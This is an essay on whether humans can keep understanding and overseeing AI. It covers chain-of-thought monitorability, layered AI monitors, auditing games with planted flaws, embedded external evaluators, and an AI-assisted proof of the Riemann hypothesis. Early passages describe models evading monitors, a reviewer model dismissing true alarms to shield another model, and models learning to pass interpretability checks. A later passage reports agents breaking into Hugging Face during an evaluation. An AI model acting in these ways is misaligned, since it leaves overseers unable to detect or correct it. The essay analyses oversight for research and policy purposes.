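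Wang and colleagues also studied how well models can control what their chain of thought reveals. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that models were bad at this. By November, Wang and colleagues had shown that training on text written by other models and training that rewards good results can each make models better at it. They call their two measures imperfect but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

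AISI's evidence supports the same conclusion. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how overseeing AI might become harder. By December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected. In simulated tests, recent models evaded monitoring more often than earlier ones.

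All this makes inspecting internals more urgent, but also makes the tools for doing so harder to test. When a model writes out its steps, researchers can compare a reading of its activations with the text. If the reading includes a step that isn't in the text, they need another way to check whether it's correct.

### Using AI to inspect AI

People could not examine a large model by hand. If naming a concept vector took one minute, naming 30 million would take 500,000 hours, or 250 years of full-time work. Naming a billion would take more than 8,000 years. So researchers have AI do most of the naming. They show a language model the texts that most strongly activate a concept and ask for a label. To check the label, they can have another model use it to predict which new texts will activate the concept, then compare the predictions with the recorded activations.

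This could keep inspection in step with AI progress, since better models are also better at inspecting models. Hubinger suggested in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* that the final fall in Olah's curve appears only because the graph assumes a human reader. If AI helps the reader, models might stay readable well past human level.

AI companies already use AI in this way to monitor their models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system in which probes check the activations, an AI reviewer looks at the model's work, AI investigators pursue suspicious cases, and people respond to what they find. Such layers can reduce the number of false alarms in the earlier example. Suppose a reviewer keeps 95 per cent of the 95 true alarms and dismisses 99 per cent of the 9,999 false ones. People would then receive about 190 alarms instead of 10,000, and nearly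 half would be real. They would still miss about 10 of the 100 harmful actions.

But that calculation assumes that the AI reviewer is honest. A reviewer could dismiss every true alarm to protect the other model, and people would see none of them. Even an honest reviewer may share the other model's blind spots if the two are copies of the same model. Developers can reduce these risks by using a weaker model that they have more reason to trust, or one that another company trained. But a weaker reviewer falls behind as the model it inspects improves, as weaker overseers did in the games of Engels and colleagues.

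Training can also undermine an honest inspector. Olah suggested that developers could use interpretability to reward models for reaching answers in the right way, much as teachers give marks for showing working. Olah and other researchers also warned, in a passage that Hubinger quotes, that a model might then learn to pass the tools' checks while still doing something wrong. Similarly, if developers keep retraining a model until a monitor stops raising alarms, they may have removed the bad behaviour or only the signs of it. It is therefore safer to keep some tools out of training and use them only for checks.

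The most direct way to test an inspection method is to plant a fault in a model and see whether researchers using the method can find it. Olah's team at OpenAI played this kind of "auditing game" in 2019. One researcher secretly altered a network, for example to make it classify pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles, and another had to find the change from the internals alone. Anthropic later gave several teams a model with a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks. Amodei reports that more than one team found the flaw and that some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

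Jordan Taylor, who led AISI's two reports, thinks people can usually find hidden goals researchers have planted in today's models, if the models are aware of them. But Taylor, giving a personal view, adds that today's conditions may be easier than future ones. Models are getting better at subverting oversight and recognising their situation, and they are taking on tasks that are harder for people to understand.

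Researchers can also plant faults to measure how far to trust an AI inspector, but they need many to justify much confidence. An inspector that found all of 60 planted faults could still be missing up to about 5 per cent of faults of that kind. Lowering that figure to 1 per cent would require it to find all of about 300. Researchers could have AI plant the faults too, but neither they nor the AI can plant a kind of fault that nobody has imagined.

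## Whether groups and shared tools can absorb more than individuals

No single researcher could examine every concept inside a large model, just as no single scientist understands all of science. Scientific communities manage by dividing the work, criticising one another and teaching newcomers. In 2015 two teams at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, published a joint estimate of the Higgs boson's mass in a paper with 5,154 authors. Probably none of them could have explained every part of the measurement, but each part had people who understood it and could answer questions, so the group met Heidari and Mohseni's condition.

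Optimists hope that people can absorb AI's discoveries in the same way, perhaps with AI helping them to pool what they know. Taylor and Ren (2025) discuss a laboratory version of this problem, the hidden profile task, in *Why humans matter most in the age of AI*. Each member of a small team has information that nobody else has, and the team can solve a puzzle only if everyone contributes. Teams often fail because members tend to discuss what they all already know. An AI might help by asking each member for the information the others lack.

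Jacob Taylor, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, tried a related method on a real problem. His team recorded a 30-minute conversation with Homi Kharas, who had worked on global poverty for more than 40 years. AI models turned the transcript into a draft strategy for ending extreme poverty, which the team then corrected. The session took 90 minutes, and a colleague thought the result compared well with the World Bank's publications. This is an anecdote from the people who invented the method, and the knowledge came from Kharas, who could tell whether the draft was right.

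Groups would find it harder to absorb new ideas if an AI supplied them. A person who makes a discovery has usually spent years on the subject and can answer questions about it. An AI's discovery comes without such an expert, so somebody has to study it afterwards, and people have less reason to do that if they can simply use the result.

### Why cheap copying may not help a group

The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed in 1988 how this incentive can cancel the benefit of sharing knowledge. Suppose a correct belief is worth 1 and the effort of finding it out oneself subtracts 0.3, leaving 0.7. Copying someone else's belief takes no effort, but the belief may be out of date because the world sometimes changes.

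The first copiers do very well because almost everyone they could copy has just checked. More people then start copying. Soon many are copying other copiers, so outdated beliefs last longer and copying becomes less reliable. People keep switching to copying until copiers are right 70 per cent of the time and so net 0.7, the same as people who check. The group is then no better off than if copying had been impossible, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

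In a simple version, everyone who investigates gets the right answer, and each copier picks a random person from the previous round. If *s* is the share of people who copy and *u* is the chance that the world has changed since that round, the share of copiers who are right settles at

*p* = (1 − *u*)(1 − *s*) / (1 − (1 − *u*)*s*)

With a 10 per cent chance of change, this gives:

| Share who copy | Copier's average gain | Investigator's gain | Group average |
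|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 74% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The group does best when about half its members copy. That split is unstable, because an investigator who switches to copying gains another 0.12. By the time switching brings no further gain, 74 per cent are copying. This saves effort, but only 78 per cent of the group hold a correct belief, compared with everyone when all of them investigated.

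### Adding an AI that everyone copies

Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers’ Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, added an AI to a simulation of 1,000 people. The AI learns from everyone at once, much as language models learn from human writing, and anyone can copy it for free. Investigating alone succeeds about 63 per cent of the time, and people with the right answer are somewhat more likely to survive to the next round. The score is roughly the share of people who have the right answer:

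| How people learn | Score |
|---|---|
| Everyone investigates alone | 0.58 |
| People may copy an AI that learns only from people | 0.58 |
| People copy that AI but investigate if its answer is wrong | 0.89 |
| People may copy an AI that investigates for itself, always succeeds and pays nothing to do so | 0.93 |

The AI alone made no difference to the score. Nor did blocking access to it whenever people could expect to do better alone, although this greatly reduced how much they relied on it. What helped was checking the answer after asking. If the AI's answer is right with probability *a* and a person working alone succeeds with probability *i*, someone who checks succeeds with probability

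1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *i*)

With *a* at 0.6 and *i* at 0.63, that comes to about 0.85, much better than either alone. But the formula assumes that people always recognise a wrong answer. The doctors in Sánchez's review often did not, and an AI's ideas will be hardest to check where they go furthest beyond what people know. So the result applies best to work that can be checked easily and reliably, such as with a formal proof.

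An AI that investigates for itself escapes the paradox in another way, by adding knowledge that no human had, but it has to be good at investigating. When it succeeded 60 per cent of the time or less, people who copied without checking gained nothing. A bad investigator could hurt even people who did check. When investigating carried no penalty for the AI but always gave it the wrong answer, their score fell from 0.89 to 0.58, as if they had no AI. The score measures only whether people have the right answer, not whether they understand it.

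In a further simulation, each use of the AI cut a person's own chance of investigating successfully by a tenth, so ten uses lowered it from 63 per cent to 22 per cent. The group's score fell below the level it had reached by investigating alone. When people could also learn from one another, they gradually moved back to human teachers, although this was more burdensome than using the AI, and the score stayed high. The simulated people had thousands of rounds to adjust to what worked best, and real institutions might not have that much time.

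### AI as mediator and fact-checker

AI can also help people examine one another's ideas. The best-known experiment is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements meant to express the group's shared view, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system ran a simulated election with those predictions and showed the group the winners. Members then criticised the leading statement, and the system revised it.

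In an experiment with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred an AI's statement of their group's shared view to one by a human mediator 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were other participants, not professionals. Groups also agreed more after the process, and the revised statements gave weight to minority objections. But the AI did not check facts, so a group could have agreed on something false. The experiment is better evidence that AI can help people decide together than that it can help them know or judge more.

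Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, tries to measure something closer to accuracy. Volunteers attach notes to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X does not simply publish the most popular ones, because a large political faction could then approve whatever suited it. Its software fits a formula to the ratings:

predicted rating = *m* + *r* + *n* + *v*ᵣ*v*ₙ

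Here *m* is the average rating, *r* is how generous the rater is, and *n* is the quality of the note. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's slant, so it accounts for approval that comes from political sympathy. If all 80 raters on one side find a note helpful and all 20 on the other side reject it, its average is 80 per cent, but viewpoint explains the whole pattern and *n* is about zero. A note that 70 per cent of each side finds helpful gets a higher *n*, despite its lower average.

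Since 2025 X has let AI systems write notes too, while people still rate them. In *Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), a language model combined existing notes on the same post into a new one, which participants preferred to the best human note 75 per cent of the time. X's system is a real-world case of the checking that worked for Collins and colleagues, since AI writes notes and people with different views accept or reject them. It has the same weakness, because an AI that learns from the ratings may get better at sounding helpful than at being right, and it can write notes far faster than volunteers can check them.

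AI can also let more people take part in a discussion. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, about a tenth of the population, voted on one another's suggestions for the city's future. They cast more than a million votes on some 4,000 statements, and software from Google's Jigsaw unit summarised where they agreed. No town meeting could have handled that many speakers. But residents know a good deal about their own city, and they would have had much less to offer on whether a new training method was safe.

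### Whether everyone ends up with the same ideas

Discussion helps most when people bring different information and make different mistakes. If 101 people judge a claim independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all defer to an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, the vote will also be right only 90 per cent of the time, so the group becomes less reliable even though the AI is much more accurate than any of its members.

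Professional Go players have already converged on some of the same openings, and experiments on writing show a similar effect. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as better on average, with the largest gains for the least creative writers. But the AI-assisted stories were about a tenth more similar to one another. Each writer had a reason to accept the help even though it made the collection less varied, much as copying in Rogers' model benefits each copier but harms the group.

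Ashkinaze and colleagues report contrary evidence in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024). They showed more than 800 people example ideas before asking for their own. People who saw many AI-written examples produced a more varied set of ideas than those who saw only human ones, though the ideas were no more creative. The results may differ from Doshi and Hauser's because their writers were using suggestions for their own stories, while these participants only saw examples.

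The largest study of AI's effect on science is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a range of topics nearly 5 per cent narrower, and the scientists who followed it up interacted 22 per cent less with one another. AI may attract researchers to questions with plenty of data, but the study cannot prove that AI caused the narrowing. Most of these papers also predate AI systems that can propose research questions. Such systems could widen the range of topics, unless scientists all use the same few models to choose what to study.

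### Who can examine the models

Shared tools let more people inspect AI. Neuronpedia, an open-source website, lets anyone look up and experiment with concepts that researchers have found and labeled in models such as Google's Gemma. A student who thinks a label is wrong can test it and send others a link to the evidence. This makes interpretability more like other sciences, where strangers can repeat an experiment. But the site mostly covers models whose weights the developers have released, and the most capable models are not among them.

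For those models, outsiders need the company's permission. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late, because some of the worst risks arise during training or while staff use the model internally. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation in July 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought.

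In October, Anthropic went further, saying in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR researchers work in Anthropic's offices with company laptops and much the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

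OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, instead sets out a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or their successors'. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception.

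NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed but welcomed credible assessors doing valuable work that nobody had forced OpenAI to allow. Apollo Research also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, since readers can otherwise mistake silence about a risk for a finding that it is small.

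Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR is too small, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR's social ties to the company would disqualify an auditor. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The objection about authority is the hardest to answer, since a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. METR can help the public judge Anthropic, but Anthropic still decides what to do.

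### What the evaluators found and could publish

METR nevertheless criticised its host in an earlier review, which found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the company's models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed, but acknowledged that they might recognise tests more often than the company believed.

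On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, so the reassurance will weaken as models improve. They also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

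METR agreed to do this light review before it received employee-like access, and based it only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Even so, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside scientist who read only the public version could have reasoned soundly and still been too confident in the monitoring.

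With deeper access, METR saw more evidence but could share less of it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table describing what it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. More readers would be useful for interpreting evidence of that kind.

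In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research had been low in July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Readers can see that two well-informed groups disagree, but they cannot examine all the evidence to decide who is right.

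In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not just their verdicts. Outsiders would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but would not have to trust their judgement calls. Published evidence would also show which evaluators did good work and help companies learn from one another, since competitors find it hard to share details privately. Similarly, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face wants repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), since a wider community can build little on a test that only six people can run.

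### Findings that are dangerous to share

Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to protect its business as well as public safety, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason counted. The safety case for secrecy is clearer for the weaknesses that AI found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They had told the US government about the weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency wanted them to pause such research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

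Open discussion usually makes knowledge more reliable, but here it could also help attackers. Security researchers often tell the maker of a faulty product first and publish after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. That works for a web browser, which can update itself overnight, but replacing a cryptographic standard can take many years because it is built into bank cards, cars and other equipment that is hard to update. Replacing it also wouldn't protect messages that someone had already recorded.

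The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that discoveries should be disclosed carefully but the research should not be slowed, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If rivals find the same weaknesses, secrecy will mainly have kept defenders from preparing.

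Outsiders can sometimes judge a secret finding without learning it. A company could show that it can break a cipher by decrypting messages that independent cryptographers had encrypted. Goldwasser helped invent a more general method, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Once convinced, engineers could stop using the cipher without knowing what was wrong with it. But the designers of its replacement would need to understand the flaw well enough to avoid repeating it, and they would want many other experts to attack the new design before anyone relied on it.

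## Mathematics in 2026 as a test case

Most mathematicians can publish everything they discover, unlike cryptographers who find a dangerous weakness, and anyone may study the results without a company's permission. A proof assistant can confirm that a formal proof is valid, so people can take as long as they like to understand it without worrying that it is wrong. Mathematicians also say that understanding is the aim of their work. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with a remark by the mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." If people cannot absorb AI's discoveries under these conditions, they will probably struggle to do so in other fields.

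Mathematicians had many AI results to absorb in 2026. De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, and that OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids, in September. The company released 377 more results in October, most of them from a single prompt, according to a digest by Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis followed in November and settled what many mathematicians consider the most important problem in their subject.

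### A proof without a paper

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

*ζ*(*s*) = 1 + 1/2*ˢ* + 1/3*ˢ* + 1/4*ˢ* + …

and extends it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and also at infinitely many other points. Riemann's hypothesis is that all those other points have a real part of exactly ½.

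The position of these zeros determines how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates that there are 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498. If the hypothesis holds, the error for primes up to *x* (once *x* is more than a few thousand) is always less than

√*x* · ln *x* / 8π

which is about 550 when *x* is a million. Thousands of published results assume the hypothesis, so a proof makes many of them certain at once, even if nobody understands it.

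On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes the note as giving the mathematics only in fragments. The argument starts from a method Stepanov used to prove a similar statement about curves over finite number systems. His method uses polynomials that have the same zero many times over, but nothing in the ordinary whole numbers obviously corresponds to a repeated zero. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating one through a long chain of "theta lifts", which carry functions from one group of symmetries to another. He admitted that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

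Alpöge released an archive of Lean code rather than a paper. It had 175,187 files, about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and almost no comments. Williams (2026) estimates in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the archive, at 17 million lines, was probably longer than all the Lean code people had ever written. Alpöge wrote that a prose version ran past 250,000 pages. Three days later he said this was a joke and the real length was about 60,000, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

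People had to trust Alpöge only until the next day, when the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and declared "full confidence" in the proof. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the archive, and two independent programs had confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several kernels had accepted the proof, including two that come with proofs of their own reliability. Volunteers ran these kernels on an inert copy, in case the original contained malicious code.

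Within about a day of the release, mathematicians knew the hypothesis was true, but nobody could explain the proof from beginning to end. According to Maier, that included Alpöge. Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in formal mathematics, said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026).

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's human-written, 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Torres reports that readers using AI found problems in it within hours. Number theorists could read the argument in the usual way, but that did not make it reliable.

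### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers began by looking for code that the proof did not need. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that automatic trimming removed at most about 8 per cent, and that the trimmed version never compiled. But the attempt showed that the final argument took up only 6.6 per cent of the archive. The rest built the tools for that argument, including a lot of established theory that nobody had yet added to Mathlib.

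On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published two complete rewrites:

| Version | Files | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Original archive | 175,187 | About 17 million |
| Readable edition, with explanations and a guide | 801 | About 300,000 |
| Compact edition | 792 | About 76,000 |

An ordinary computer can build the compact edition in one or two hours, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran a full set of checks on the compact edition at the University of Waterloo. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that by 26 November six kernels had accepted this edition and confirmed that it proved the same five theorems as the original.

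Jay converts 76,000 lines into fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, but that estimate relies on Alpöge's joke. Using 60,000 pages for the original, which had 14.7 million lines by the count Jay uses, gives

60,000 × 76,000 / 14,700,000 ≈ 310 pages

Even this figure is probably too low, because Sernau's team made the compact edition as short as possible, so each line likely needs more explanation than a line of the original.

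Rubinstein had meanwhile been writing an explanation for human readers, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. A 164-page first draft appeared the day after the announcement, and a 265-page version followed a day later. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality but does not prove that inequality. It reduces the inequality to thirteen further hypotheses and proves none of them outright.

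*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, divides the proof into fourteen components and links them to the code. In outline, the proof first establishes an upper bound on a certain sum over the primes. The bound grows barely faster than the square root of *x* and holds throughout arbitrarily late ranges from some *Y* to *Y*^(3/2), such as ten thousand to a million. A zero with a real part above ½ would eventually make the sum exceed the bound, so no such zero can exist. A symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros with a real part below ½. Number theorists understand these last two steps well. Nearly all the difficulty is in establishing the bound, the step that uses Claude's idea and contains the gaps in Rubinstein's draft.

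Other readers made tools for exploring the code. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* is a zoomable map of every file, coloured by field of mathematics. Its maker warns that the program's field labels match a language model's only about half the time. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians filled a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne discuss the proof, as Plus Maths reports in *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. By then specialists had a map of the argument and a much shorter text. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson still expected it to take years to distil the ideas, according to Torres.

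### Results that people absorbed sooner

Some AI results take much less time to absorb. An earlier one from Claude showed that more than two-thirds of the zeta function's non-trivial zeros lie on Riemann's line. Three weeks after Anthropic announced it, the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in Bonn scheduled a talk for a general mathematical audience, Lamzouri's *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*. Number theorists had spent decades raising the proportion of zeros proven to lie on the line, so the new result extended work they already knew.

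The matrix multiplication method that OpenAI published in October is another contrast. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices in the obvious way takes about *n*³ steps. Decades of research had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and the new method reduced it to 2.25. For very large matrices, doubling *n* therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8 instead of 8. Maier's November article, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that outside researchers have since re-proved the result.

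A re-proof is better evidence of understanding than a successful compilation, because whoever writes it normally has to know which ideas the proof depends on. A method is also easier to study than most theorems, since readers can follow its steps and count the operations. OpenAI's later proof that no method can beat 2.25 came out only on 24 November, so outsiders have had less than two weeks to study it.

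People can learn from formal checking if they do the work themselves. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) recounts how the mathematician Peter Scholze asked the Lean community in 2021 to validate and clarify a difficult new proof. The people who wrote the formal proof had to understand each step well enough to express it in Lean. Claude's code for the Riemann hypothesis arrived complete, so volunteers could confirm it without learning any number theory.

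### Proof abundance

Mathematicians were arguing about this well before the Riemann proof. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a statement that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems. But they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and think AI companies damage mathematics by treating its problems as a benchmark.

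The proxy used to work because solving a famous problem required a new insight. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution until a student could learn it from a textbook. Supervisors also gave students problems mainly to develop their skills. An AI can supply the answer without any of this happening. The medallists fear that its ideas will never become part of mathematics unless people are willing to develop them. They also object that companies rush to announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new methods or credited earlier work.

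Terence Tao, one of the 25, had given a fuller account in a lecture that summer. In the written version, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), he describes a move from proof scarcity to "proof abundance" and divides work on a proof into five stages. Someone finds the proof, verifies it and explains it clearly, then other mathematicians digest and accept it, and work it into the standard theory that students learn. AI speeds up the first two stages most, so results will pile up waiting for the other three.

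The Riemann proof fits this description. Finding it took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November, according to Alpöge's timeline. Volunteers verified it in about a day. Two weeks later, the third stage had begun but was far from finished. Tao considers the last stage the slowest and most valuable.

Better writing by AI would help, but Tao warns that a proof can be too polished. People usually leave traces of what they found hard, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and readers use these to tell where to slow down. An AI may present routine and difficult steps as equally easy. Tao therefore wants mathematicians to give more credit for explaining and refereeing, and less for being first. He also proposes that authors publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it: "A proof that no human can properly explain should be viewed as incomplete".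 By that standard, Alpöge's proof was incomplete, although it was correct.

De Toffoli and Duede go further and define a proof as something people can share and understand, which would exclude Alpöge's code. This is partly a dispute about the word "proof". The thousands of results that assume the hypothesis depend on it being true, and the kernels have verified that it is.

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind expects the medallists' objections to become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Nguyen points out that standards of understanding have changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages written over decades, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. A "village" of mathematicians may have to interpret AI's proofs the same way. But the classification,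 unlike Claude's proof, had a human expert for each part from the start, because people wrote it piece by piece.

András Juhász, an Oxford professor, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians should protect people's ability to understand the subject, not preserve unsolved problems to keep a familiar way of working. In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) similarly accepts that AI has separated solving problems from understanding them, and suggests that people take on harder problems and focus on deciding which questions matter. Riemann introduced a new conception of geometry in a lecture in the 1850s, and its value took decades to become clear, far too long for any training procedure to reward. Avigad also thought in October that AI's solutions mostly combined existing techniques. Six weeks later, Alpöge credited Claude with the central new idea of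 the Riemann proof, which makes it riskier to rely on people keeping the creative part of mathematics.

### More people, or slower machines

Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, wants many more people to work on understanding the mathematics that AI produces. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (Sahai, 2026), he imagines many research groups, each spending a term or a year studying one set of ideas from an AI, with AI's help. If only a tenth of OpenAI's 377 October results each deserved a year of study by a group of five, that single release would require almost 190 person-years of work. Sahai expects AI to make each mathematician more effective, but doubts that this will reduce the number needed, because people take time to understand ideas deeply.

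Sahai wants society to pay for this partly as a safeguard. In his example, an AI designs a fusion power plant that works on principles nobody had thought of and would produce a terawatt, about as much as a thousand large nuclear reactors. Robots are ready to build it, but before approving it, people would need to know how failures could be contained and what would happen to the stored energy if the plant shut down. Even if the AI proved the design safe in a mathematical model, somebody would have to judge whether the model matched the plant. He proposes a "deployable intellectual reserve" of mathematically trained people whom society could call on for such questions.

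While Sahai is mainly concerned with how people can know enough to decide, Po-Shen Loh, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, focuses on who makes the decisions. In *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* (Loh, 2026), he argues that no species has ever handed control to a less capable one, so humans should not expect AI to give control back. He therefore wants a human expert in charge at every control point, from banking to drinking water. There would be far more of these posts than qualified people, and Loh predicts that control points without an expert will fail. AI companies would then either slow down to the pace of the people who can oversee their systems, or disasters would force them to.

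That prediction assumes that the failures would be frequent and obvious, and that companies would respond by hiring people, but they might install a better AI instead. Loh's proposal is stronger as a rule for governments to impose than as a forecast of what employers will do. Mathematicians had no power to impose rules on the release of the Riemann proof. Alpöge chose the form of the release and discussed its timing with Anthropic's leaders. The profession had no say in either, even though thousands of people signed the medallists' statement.

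Filipe Campante of Johns Hopkins University expects demand for experts to survive without a rule. In *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less* (Campante, 2026), he asks what use knowledge is if people cannot understand it well enough to apply it. Experts who can work out what an AI has done may become more valuable even as AI erodes their expertise. He compares them to news outlets that can tell real footage from fake, which readers have more reason to pay for when they cannot tell the difference themselves.

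Both effects can happen at once, but the balance between them may not last. Suppose experts can explain 90 of the 100 important results in a year. If AI raises the total to 1,000 and experts can explain only 30 per cent, their help is worth having on 300 results. If their share later falls to 5 per cent, that number drops to 50, fewer than the original 90. Campante's premise also has exceptions. Biologists use AlphaFold's predictions without being able to reproduce them, and number theorists can already use the Riemann hypothesis as an assumption.

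### When machines become the better judges

Some of the mathematicians' critics think they should simply adapt. Loh reports that the economist Joshua Gans thinks the dispute is about incumbents losing control of their field. Sahai takes seriously the view that AI should answer the safety questions about the fusion plant and decide whether to build it. Sahai also accepts that adding people does not automatically improve a technical decision.

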